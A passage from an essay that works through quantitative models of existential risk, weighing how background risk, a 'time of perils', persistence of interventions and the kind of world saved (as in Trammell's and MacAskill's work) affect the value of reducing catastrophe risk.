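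If the programme lowers biological risk in every century, background risk counts twice, because it shortens the future and also reduces the number of later centuries in which the programme does good. The cost per life-year is roughly proportional to the square of the total risk. On the estimate of biological risk used earlier, a life-year costs $7,100 to $20,000 at a total risk of 20 per cent and $18 to $50 at 1 per cent, which is about four hundred times less. The lower range matches Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original estimate, but only by coincidence. Their million years contain 10,000 centuries, and 1/r² is also 10,000 when r is 1 per cent.

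Thorstad concludes that the usual argument from high risk can backfire, because a higher estimate of background risk makes any one programme less valuable. Suppose b is 1 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's biological risk is then worth 0.05v if n is also 1 per cent, but only 0.005v if n is 19 per cent.

However, this applies to n and not to b. If n stays at 19 per cent and b turns out to be 5 per cent instead of 1, removing a tenth of the biological risk is worth 0.021v, about four times as much as before. Someone who wants money for pandemic prevention can still argue that pandemics are more dangerous than people think, but the claim that humanity will probably destroy itself in some other way weakens her case. Thorstad also concedes in a footnote that lower background risk might make the remaining risk harder to reduce.

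### Uncertainty about the level of risk

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post on the same argument, wrote that one merit of such a simple model is that critics can say exactly which parameter they think should not be constant. Critics usually pick r. In *x-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell grants that a constant and substantial risk may doom humanity sooner or later, but thinks this is far from certain. He would divide his credence between that possibility and others in which the risk varies.

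*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the EA Forum, gives an example of how uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction affects the chance of long-term survival. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, put that risk at 0.1 per cent. At that rate humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, which is plausible according to the post, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which the post considers implausible. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally credible should put the chance of surviving ten thousand years at about 18 per cent, the average of almost zero and 37 per cent. Using the average *rate*, 0.055 per cent, would wrongly give only 0.4 per cent. The difference is large because, if humanity lasts that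 long, the risk was almost certainly low from the start.

The same thing happens to the value of reducing risk. Suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, which average 10.05 per cent.

| Policy | r = 20% | r = 0.1% | Equal credence in both | Using the average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by d | 5 × d × v | 1,000 × d × v | about 500 × d × v | about 10 × d × v |
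| Remove a fraction f of this century's risk | f × v | f × v | f × v | f × v |
| The same, with linear growth in value | 5 × f × v | 1,000 × f × v | about 500 × f × v | about 10 × f × v |

The first row is the critics' best case, because putting a single best guess for r into the Simple Model undervalues an absolute cut by a factor of fifty. But the row overstates what a cut can achieve, since a risk of 0.1 per cent cannot fall by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest cut possible in both worlds is therefore worth about half a century. The second row shows that a proportional cut is worth f × v in each world, and so f × v however anyone divides their credence between them. Uncertainty about a *constant* r cannot by itself make this century's safety worth more than one century.

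Uncertainty about the level of risk matters much more when another assumption is dropped. Suppose risk is the same in every century and equally likely to be 20 or 0.1 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 50 centuries if the value of each century grows linearly, and about 100,000 if it grows quadratically. The uncertainty also matters if later risk can differ from this century's. If this century's risk is 20 per cent and later risk is equally likely to be 20 or 0.1 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about ten centuries, a hundred times as much as in the Simple Model. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the present is a time of perils, meaning that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

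*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives several reasons to take seriously the possibility that risk will fall. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. Some suspected dangers may not be real, in this century or any other. A benign superintelligence or the settlement of space might also protect humanity from other risks. The post puts the chance that something will secure long-term survival at five or ten per cent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement.

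A great deal depends on judgements like that, because two ways of spreading credence about r that could both pass for open-minded give very different results. If this century's risk is 20 per cent, a policy that removes a tenth of it is worth about 1.2 centuries when credence about later risk is spread evenly over every value from one in a million to 20 per cent. The same policy is worth about 1,600 centuries when credence is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a risk between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent is as likely as one between 1 and 10 per cent.

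Chappell argues that even if a model on which little is at stake deserves 99 per cent of our credence, the remaining 1 per cent, given to a very valuable future, can be enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Whether it is enough depends on how low the later risk is in that unlikely case. If we give 99 per cent credence to a later risk of 20 per cent and 1 per cent to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, surviving this century is worth about 15v, compared with 5v if we were certain of the 20 per cent risk. If we lower the 0.1 per cent figure to one in a million, survival is worth about 10,000v.

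Thorstad replied in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects that his critics assign substantial probabilities to optimistic claims without arguing for them. Anyone can invent other claims, including ones on which the future is terrible. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The versions of the time of perils that produce the largest values combine several strong claims: risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even one as high as 10⁻¹⁵.

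He also argues that an advocate who accepts a low probability for the time of perils, another for enormous populations and a third for the right moral theory has to multiply them, and that each one lowers the expected value by orders of magnitude. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on 10⁵² future people to outweigh every objection. It has less force against someone who needs only a few thousand centuries of safety and has a single doubtful premise.

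Chappell answered in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove any particular probability. *High risk, low reward* describes the arguments for the time of perils as inconclusive, and Chappell is right that an inconclusive case does not justify leaving a hypothesis out of an expected-value calculation. Thorstad is right that giving the hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent needs justification. He also asks for evidence of the right claim, that the danger is high now and will later be low. Someone who thinks that the risk is low in every century needs no elaborate assumptions, but without growth in value she gets no more than f × v from the Simple Model. To get much more, she has to believe that the danger will fall from high to low.

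## A dangerous period followed by lasting safety

Many people who think existential risk is high today accept the time of perils hypothesis, which says that the risk will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent technologies that could destroy them. In Sagan's account, some civilisations learn to limit their use of these technologies and become safe, and the others perish.

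### What it is worth to survive the danger

*High risk, low reward* turns the hypothesis into a calculation. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries, counting this one, and q in every century after that. If a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the value gained within the dangerous period, which is always less than the value of one century. The rest is the value gained after that period. The policy raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries with probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. The safe future that follows is worth v(1 − q)/q, by the same sum as in the Simple Model.

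If q is 0.01 per cent, the safe future is worth 9,999 centuries. If r is 20 per cent and the danger lasts three centuries, removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.2 × 0.8² × 9,999v, or about 1,280 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, removing that risk is worth only about 29 centuries. The table shows the results for other cases. All these figures leave out the value within the dangerous period.

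| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 3 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13v | 2.7v | 0.3v | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 128v | 27v | 2.9v | 0.004v |
| 0.01% | 1,280v | 268v | 29v | 0.04v |
| One in a million | 128,000v | 26,800v | 2,880v | 3.6v |

A lower later risk makes the safe future last longer, but humanity has to survive the whole dangerous period to reach it. Each extra century of danger reduces the value by a fifth. Making the later risk ten times lower makes the value about ten times higher, which offsets about ten extra centuries of danger.

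Thorstad compares this situation to that of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, she should do a great deal to survive today. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time she has. In his numerical example, a policy removes a tenth of this century's risk and the danger lasts two centuries, which makes the policy worth 160 centuries. The paper's text gives the later risk as 0.1 per cent, but its formula and table show that it has to be 0.01 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the policy is worth 16 centuries.

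Under this hypothesis, believing that present risk is high can strengthen the case for acting now. In the Simple Model, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. But if the danger lasts three centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent, removing all of this century's risk is worth about 192 centuries when r is 2 per cent and 1,280 when r is 20 per cent. The product r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of dangerous centuries, is largest when r equals 1/N. A higher risk therefore makes the policy more valuable up to about 33 per cent if the danger lasts three centuries, but only up to 5 per cent if it lasts twenty.

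### Reasons to expect lasting safety

A fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make the risk two thousand times smaller. Thorstad points out that pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented new and destructive technologies. Since future technology will probably be more powerful still, the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Someone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will change.

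Sagan's answer was that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle its power, and that it would be much safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why we should expect this or how it would lower the risk so far. Taking unity as an example, he argues that a government that answers to 5 per cent of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to protect if it answered to everyone. Reducing existential risk would then become at most twenty times as important to it, which is far less than a factor of two thousand.

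However, the factor of twenty limits how much more a government would care about the risk, and the risk itself could fall by more or less. If each country leaves the work to others, or keeps dangerous weapons because it distrusts its rivals, uniting humanity might remove the problem altogether. Improvements can also multiply, so two separate twentyfold reductions would lower the risk from 20 to 0.05 per cent. If that happened after three centuries, removing this century's risk would be worth about 256 centuries. Thorstad accepts that a combination of virtues might be enough, but nobody has yet explained in detail how.

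He also doubts that governments will become much more patient. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments think further ahead, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are. I think this objection is weaker than it first seems, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time.

A risk of 0.01 per cent per century is about one in a million per year, which is still 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Governments spend a lot to prevent that many deaths, and voters can support this spending without caring about the distant future.

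Economic growth might also pay for safety. Thorstad considers a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. In the model, some people produce consumer goods and others produce safety, and better technology makes both groups more productive. Risk is proportional to Cᵃ/Hᵇ, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and a and b are constants. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety. Risk falls when b times the growth rate of H exceeds a times the growth rate of C. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, if a society divides its resources optimally, risk may rise for a while but eventually falls towards zero. It falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

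Humanity's chance of lasting survival depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. If a risk of 20 per cent per century fell each year by 1 per cent of its level the year before, and kept doing so for ever, humanity would have about an 80 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it fell by 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 11 per cent.

Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, while most pessimists worry about artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, which come from new technology. Slower consumption would do little about these risks, and safety research can itself be dangerous. For instance, methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. In the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one contributor suggests, but hasn't checked, that the model's long-run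 result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, it may not matter much whether consumption or technology causes the risk, provided safety improves faster. But a sceptic doubts the model's assumption that safety research works this well.

Thorstad also objects that societies do not divide their resources optimally. Every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let others pay, and short election cycles make this worse. A possible reply is that even a selfish country has more reason to buy safety as it gets richer, so these problems may only delay the fall in risk. Even so, if the risk is 20 per cent per century, a delay of two centuries would reduce the value of acting now by 36 per cent.

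Sagan also hoped that settling other planets would make humanity safe, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that nothing else can make us safe in the long run. A supervolcano on Earth would not harm a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. But Ord puts the total risk over the next century at one in six, with all natural risks together at one in ten thousand and climate change at one in a thousand, so removing both would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligent machine in control of Earth, or that people who released a deadly pathogen here would be unable to send it to Mars too. Settlements light-years apart would have more warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

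Advocates of settlement can reply that having more settlements lowers the chance of losing them all. If each of six settlements had an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be about 0.006 per cent. But that figure depends entirely on the risks being independent. If a quarter of the original risk came from dangers that could reach every settlement at once, the total risk would never fall below 5 per cent per century, however many planets people lived on. A future with that much risk is worth only 19 centuries.

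The last argument is that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting a single system in charge of managing existential risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. The omission matters because Ord and many other pessimists think AI is the largest risk, and they may expect it to bring both the danger and the safety that follows. If AI ended the dangerous period this century, N would be 1, and removing a 20 per cent risk would be worth about 2,000 centuries.

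However, surviving the arrival of advanced AI does not bring lasting safety if the other risks remain. Ord estimates the risk at one in ten from AI and one in six in total, which leaves about 7.4 per cent from the other risks if all the risks are independent. If the other risks stay at that level in every later century, removing the risk from AI is worth only 1.25 centuries, even if AI is never dangerous again. If AI helped to lower the total later risk to 0.01 per cent per century, removing the risk from AI would be worth about 926 centuries. So the argument depends mostly on whether AI would protect humanity from the other risks.

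In his 2022 working paper, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad calls the hypothesis "probably false", while in the later paper he says only that it is not well supported. The later wording fits his arguments better, because he shows that several routes to safety are speculative but does not examine the one many pessimists rely on most.

### Twenty possible futures

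The research organisation Rethink Priorities has extended these calculations to more kinds of future. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán, calculates risk and value year by year instead of century by century. The organisation's summary, *How bad would human extinction be?*, accompanies the report.

The model combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value, which makes twenty scenarios. Risk may stay constant, fall after a time of perils, rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The report calls the dangerous periods "great filters", so the time of perils scenario has one filter. The value of a year may stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve, growing quickly and then leveling off.

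Muñoz Morán gives an example in which the risk is about 20 per cent over the first century and 0.01 per cent per *year* after that, and the universe lasts ten thousand years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years like the present one. He thinks a cut of 0.01 per cent, or one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, is more realistic. The table gives the value of such a cut if it lasts five years, in the same unit.

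| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest figure is about four hours of the present world, or about four million years of life across eight billion people. The largest is about a hundred million times greater. A time of perils makes the cut in risk about eighteen times more valuable when value is constant, but more than a hundred thousand times when value grows cubically. A second filter lowers the value by about a fifth, because humanity has to survive another dangerous period to reach most of the future. A gradual decline in risk makes little difference here, but only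 because the decline is slow at the model's settings.

A tiny credence in one of the twenty scenarios can overshadow the others, even though the value is finite in all of them. If someone gives one chance in a million to the time of perils with cubic growth, that scenario still contributes about 0.05 years to the expected value of the cut in risk, a hundred times what the cut is worth if risk and value both stay constant. Rethink Priorities wrongly infers from the finite values that this will not happen. Muñoz Morán is more careful when he warns that we should not have much confidence in any single estimate.

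The values are finite partly because the risk never falls to zero. In the model, the risk after the dangerous period is 0.01 per cent per year, or about 1 per cent per century. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is less than 10⁻⁴³. If the later risk were 0.01 per cent per century instead, the figure of 0.009 years in the table would be about 0.9 years.

Assuming a fixed later risk may also be a mistake, because each century humanity survives is evidence that the risk is lower than previously thought. Suppose someone initially considers every constant risk per century from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. She should put the chance of extinction at one half in the first century, one third in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth if humanity survives until then. Her expected number of future centuries is infinite, even though she never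 assumed that the world would become safer. Her starting point is arbitrary, but the example shows how much the results depend on assumptions about the very long run.

### How long a reduction in risk lasts

Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long an action lowers risk. A law might lower risk until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. He suggests persistence is unlikely to exceed fifty years, because political and technological changes weaken most effects and someone else might have done something similar later anyway. Actions that lower risk a lot and for a long time are probably rare.

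In the time of perils scenario with constant value, a 0.01 per cent cut in risk is worth 0.0018 years if it lasts one year, 0.088 if it lasts fifty and 0.21 if it lasts five hundred. The value grows almost in proportion to how long the cut lasts up to fifty years, then much more slowly because most of the danger is over within a century. If the cut lasts two thousand years, it is worth 0.31 years in the time of perils and 0.38 with two great filters, because it also helps humanity survive the second filter.

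By the report's own numbers, when risk and value are constant, an extra year of persistence is worth about 20 per cent less for an action that lasts a hundred years than for one that lasts one year. Reducing risk in a later year helps only if humanity is still there, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first hundred years. This difference is modest, but the report says the extra year is much more valuable for the shorter action.

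A brief cut in risk can also have a very long effect. Under a time of perils with cubic growth, a 0.01 per cent cut lasting one year is worth 10,900 years. The law or programme behind the cut may end long before its effects do, because the people it saves have descendants.

### Does preventing extinction only delay it?

Vasco Grilo doubts that preventing extinction in the near term has such long effects. He accepts that the expected value of the future may be astronomical, but he thinks an intervention that makes extinction less likely mostly raises the probability of slightly better outcomes, such as the last human dying in 2050 instead of 2049. If a pen disappears from a desk within ten minutes, it is much more likely to be elsewhere in the room than on Mars. Similarly, when an intervention lowers the probability of extinction, Grilo expects that probability to move to outcomes of similar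 value, with almost none going to the astronomically good ones.

The analogy is flawed because two outcomes can differ by only one event and still be far apart in value. For example, a healthy young castaway might be able to reach the nearest port only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades, so something that helps her survive it does much more than delay her death by a day. Whether humanity is in a similar position depends on the risks that remain after it has escaped extinction this year.

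With a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the risk in any one year is about 0.22 per cent. If an intervention prevents extinction this year, and the world it saves is no more fragile than usual, that world has only about a 0.22 per cent chance of going extinct next year. If the dangerous period lasts three centuries, the world has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving it and reaching lasting safety. If the period lasts twenty centuries, that chance is only about 1.2 per cent. Grilo's conclusion is therefore closer to the truth when the danger lasts longer, although the saved world would probably still last for centuries.

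He could reply that the saved worlds are more fragile than usual. This would reduce the value of saving them, but they would have to be very fragile for that value to be negligible. If a saved world faced a 40 per cent risk in each of the next two centuries instead of 20 per cent, its chance of surviving both would fall from 64 to 36 per cent. At 90 per cent per century, the chance would be 1 per cent.

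Grilo also points out that the measured effects of programmes in areas such as global health fade within decades, and he knows of no intervention whose estimated effects on welfare last more than a few centuries. He takes this as strong evidence against permanent effects. This record is a good reason to doubt that a new institution will lower risk for a thousand years. But none of these programmes affected whether humanity would survive, and extinction is permanent in a way that poverty and disease are not. Grilo is right that advocates should argue for the link between surviving the next few decades and having a very long future, since that link fails if later risk stays high.

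### Working towards safety directly

People could try to make lasting safety come sooner, or make the safe period safer, instead of lowering today's risk. The table compares these aims when r is 20 per cent and the later risk is 0.01 per cent, again leaving out the value within the dangerous period.

| Achievement | Danger lasts 3 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tenth of this century's risk | 128v | 2.9v |
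| Removing all of this century's risk | 1,280v | 29v |
| Bringing lasting safety forward by a century | 1,280v | 29v |
| Halving the later risk | 5,120v | 115v |

Bringing safety forward by a century is worth the same as removing all of this century's risk, because either way humanity has one fewer dangerous century to survive. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth as much as bringing safety forward by about eleven years. Halving the later risk is worth four times as much as removing all of this century's risk, but the effect must last roughly a million years.

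These figures assume that safety is certain to arrive if humanity survives long enough. Suppose safety has only a 10 per cent chance of ever arriving, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. If the dangerous period lasts three centuries, removing all of this century's risk is then worth about 128 centuries. Raising the chance of lasting safety from 10 to 11 per cent is worth about 51 centuries, so raising it by 2.5 percentage points is as good as removing all of this century's risk. The increase needed would be 12.5 points if the chance were already 50 per cent, and only about a quarter of a point if it were 1 per cent. The length of the dangerous period does not affect this comparison, because humanity has to survive it either way.

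Scepticism about lasting safety therefore makes it more valuable to raise the probability of lasting safety by a percentage point, compared with lowering today's risk. But that probability may also be harder to raise. If Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how wisdom or better institutions would make humanity safe, it is difficult to know which projects would help, whereas there are more concrete ways to make a pandemic less likely.

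The two aims can also conflict. Faster technological progress might bring lasting safety sooner but make this century more dangerous. If it brought safety fifty years sooner, it would be worth accepting a rise in this century's risk from 20 to about 28 per cent, but no more. A world government might bring safety sooner but lock in bad values, which would make every safe century worth less.

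## Averting a nuclear war compared with averting an asteroid impact

Most of the calculations so far assume that a saved future is equally valuable whichever catastrophe was averted. In *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), the economist Philip Trammell argues that the type of catastrophe can matter a great deal. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, but a war that would end humanity is more likely in a violent world. Deflecting an asteroid therefore saves a typical world, while preventing such a war probably saves a violent one, whose future may be worth less.

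The "worlds" in this argument are hypotheses about what the one actual world is like. Trammell considers two. In the first, which he associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, violence keeps declining until humanity is permanently at peace. In the second, some anger and impulsiveness always remain, and the rate of world wars can never fall below, say, one per century. A commenter objected that Pinker attributes the decline to trade, social norms and the growing power of women, and thinks human nature is as violent as ever. Trammell replied that his hypotheses concern only how far the decline can go, whatever causes it.

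In the extreme case, the violent future is worse than no future at all, so a final war would prevent a worse outcome. Someone who believed this might want to deflect asteroids but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. A weaker assumption is enough for the argument, however. If violent futures are good but less good than peaceful ones, preventing a war is still worth doing, though worth less than preventing an equally likely asteroid impact.

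### Averaging over kinds of world

If an intervention has different effects in different kinds of world, its value is

G = Σ pₖ × dₖ × Fₖ

where pₖ is the probability that our world is of kind k, dₖ is the cut in risk if it is, in percentage points, and Fₖ is the value of its future given survival. We cannot simply multiply the average cut by the average value, unless the size of the cut is unrelated to the value of the future.

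MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example of the argument in *Supplement* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They suppose that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a future worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one and a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. For a badly run world, these figures are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. The table adds to their example two programmes that each reduce the risk by one percentage point on average.

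| | Well-run world | Badly-run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given survival | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Equal cut in both worlds | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Cut of 5 per cent of the risk | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 1 point |

The equal cut is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 19% + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1%, or 0.1 per cent of the best feasible future. The proportional cut is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × 19% + 0.5 × 0.019 × 1%, or 0.019 per cent. Preventing a catastrophe therefore saves a future worth, on average, 10 per cent of the best feasible future under the equal cut, but only 1.9 per cent under the proportional cut.

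MacAskill and Trammell get the 1.9 per cent from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. They assume that the probability of getting this evidence in each world equals the risk there, so the probability that our world is badly run rises from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

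The expected value of the future we have saved is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Half of this comes from the well-run world, even though that world accounts for only one in twenty of the catastrophes prevented.

This matters even if nobody learns that the intervention worked. In a 2022 comment on Trammell's post, Lukas Gloor wondered whether it was fishy to imagine only the worlds in which one's own contribution makes the difference. This is legitimate under the formula because the outcome is the same with or without the intervention if no catastrophe was coming or the intervention would have failed to stop it, so those cases add nothing to the intervention's value.

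The discount is slightly larger than MacAskill and Trammell suggest. In their model, F is the value of the future given survival. Badly run worlds survive less often, so they make up only 39 per cent of surviving futures, and the average surviving future is worth 12 per cent of the best. Using F to value a proportional cut in risk would therefore overestimate its value by a factor of about six, rather than five. Eliminating the 20 per cent risk would raise the expected value of the future only from 9.6 to 10 per cent of the best.

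### Which cuts are proportional

The fall to 1.9 per cent depends on the intervention removing the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. If it instead removes the same number of percentage points in both, a prevented catastrophe is equally likely to have come from either world, so the probability that our world is badly run stays at 50 per cent and the value of the saved future stays at 10 per cent.

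It is natural to assume an equal cut in both worlds for asteroids, because the way people run the world does not affect how many are on course to hit it. An equal cut is harder to imagine for war. To remove one percentage point of risk in both worlds, a programme would have to eliminate half of the risk in the well-run world but only a thirty-eighth in the badly-run one, so it would be proportionally nineteen times as effective in the well-run world. Some programmes might come close to that ratio, such as a treaty that works only if governments keep their promises. If the treaty removed half of the risk in the well-run world and a hundredth in the badly-run one, the average future it saved would be worth about 14 per cent of the best, which is more than the average future saved from an asteroid.

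An intervention may also lower risk by making the world better. Trammell considers projects that start far "upstream", such as making people more cooperative in general. Such a project prevents a war only if people do become more cooperative, which is a good sign for the future. When a commenter suggested persuading people to extend moral concern to more beings, Trammell liked the idea partly for this reason. Such persuasion would lower the risk of war only if it also succeeded in other ways, so the worlds it saved would mostly be good ones.

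If a badly run world's future remains worth 1 per cent of the best future, lowering that world's risk from 38 to 2 per cent raises its expected value by 0.36 per cent of the best future's value. Turning it into a well-run world lowers the risk by the same amount but raises the expected value by 18 per cent of the best future's value, fifty times as much. Changing how people run the world is presumably much harder than preventing one war, though perhaps not fifty times harder.

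MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to apply a similar discount to work that raises the value of the future given survival. In their example, raising that value by one point is worth 0.98 points in the well-run world and 0.62 in the badly-run one, so which world benefits matters much less.

### Danger after a near miss

A world that nearly destroyed itself once may also be more likely to destroy itself later. MacAskill (2026) discusses this in footnotes to the forum version of *Supplement*. Nobody knows how high the risk of catastrophe is each year, and most preventable catastrophes happen in worlds where it is high. A world where someone has just prevented one therefore probably has a lower chance of surviving the following centuries. The main model leaves this out by assuming that later survival is equally likely whatever people do now.

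To include the later danger, we multiply each term of the formula by the chance that that kind of world survives it. Suppose the two worlds keep their risks of 2 and 38 per cent per century for five more centuries. The well-run world then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving those centuries and the badly-run one has a 9 per cent chance, so the average is 50 per cent. But a world saved by a proportional cut has a 95 per cent chance of being badly run, so its chance of surviving them is only 13 per cent. Even if both worlds had equally good futures, each point of risk removed by a proportional cut would be worth only about a quarter as much as a point removed by an equal cut. With the original values of 19 per cent for the well-run world's future and 1 per cent for the badly-run world's, it would be worth about a ninth as much.

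The same reasoning explains why, in Thorstad's Simple Model, uncertainty about the level of risk does not make a proportional cut in this century's risk more valuable. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20 or 0.1 per cent. If such a cut prevents a catastrophe, there is a 99.5 per cent probability that the risk is 20 per cent, so the average future it saves is worth about ten centuries. Removing all of this century's risk is worth that amount multiplied by the average risk of 10 per cent, or roughly one century.

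Humanity's survival through a quiet century is evidence that the risk is low. But survival can also be bad news, because a century that would have ended in disaster without a last-minute rescue makes a high risk more likely.

The observation itself does not make the world more or less dangerous in either case. This is the distinction Greaves draws between what an event causes and what it indicates. In reply to a reader, Trammell gave the example of bunkers full of canned beans, which would save humanity only after bombs had destroyed most of the world. That damage alone would make the future worse. Trammell's main argument also applies when diplomats prevent the war, because a world that needed saving is probably more prone to war than we thought.

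A near miss might frighten people into being more careful, but only if they noticed it. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Supplement*, MacAskill considers whether disasters that kill many people without ending humanity could have this effect. He thinks the benefit is real but limited, because the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19.

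The link between earlier and later danger can also affect the choice of method. One commenter on Trammell's post argued that if a programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction, there must be people who want to cause massive harm and are able to, and they may turn to another technology next. A general defence against such people could then be worth more than a defence against one kind of pathogen, even if it prevented no more attacks this century.

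### When dangerous worlds are the valuable ones

High risk can also go with a more valuable future, as in MacAskill and Trammell's example about artificial intelligence. Nobody knows how much an AI system with the best possible algorithms could achieve with a given amount of computation. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may develop dangerous abilities quickly, which makes it more likely to take control from humanity. But a civilisation that survived could also create more value with the same computation. Someone who prevents an AI takeover is therefore more likely to have saved one of the more valuable worlds.

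Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One has a 30 per cent risk and a future worth two units, and the other has a 10 per cent risk and a future worth one. The average future is worth 1.5 units. A programme that removes the same fraction of the risk in either world is three times as likely to save the more valuable world as the other, so the futures it saves are worth 1.75 units on average.

Such comparisons need a fixed measure of value. F is a share of the best feasible future, so if we learned from new evidence that the best feasible future was worse than we had thought, F could rise even though the expected value of the future had fallen. MacAskill and Trammell therefore compare every future with the one that seemed to be the best feasible before the new evidence.

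They think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, mainly because it is unclear how closely algorithmic efficiency is related to either risk or value, but they admit that this is debatable. Both arguments can be right, since a world might be badly run and also have very efficient algorithms. But efficient algorithms have little to do with nuclear war, so the contrary example does not offset the discount on averting one. One commenter on Trammell's post guessed that careful analysis would lead people to emphasize AI more and nuclear weapons less. He expected it to also count against approaches to AI safety that risk creating a system whose goals are almost right.

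### Accidents and changing behaviour

Several readers doubted that we can infer much about the future from the prevention of a nuclear war. One pointed out that much of the danger comes from accidents, such as false alarms, which don't show that a world is violent. Trammell conceded that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work should also prevent accidents, and that its work may not differ much from deflecting asteroids. But he added that if any of its effort goes into preventing deliberate wars, it still disproportionately saves violent worlds.

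The discount shrinks more when accidents make up a larger share of the risk. Suppose accidents account for ten percentage points of the risk in both of MacAskill and Trammell's worlds, and deliberate wars add one point in the well-run world and nineteen in the badly-run one. The average risk is still 20 per cent, but if a proportional cut in risk saves the world, the probability that it is the badly-run one is now 72.5 per cent. The average saved future is then worth about 6 per cent as much as the best future, instead of 1.9 per cent.

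That may be too generous to the accident objection, because accidents are probably also more common in badly run worlds. A false alarm is most dangerous when governments distrust each other and keep their missiles ready to launch. The objection is therefore stronger against Trammell's original example, which is about violence, than against the later version, which is about how well people run the world.

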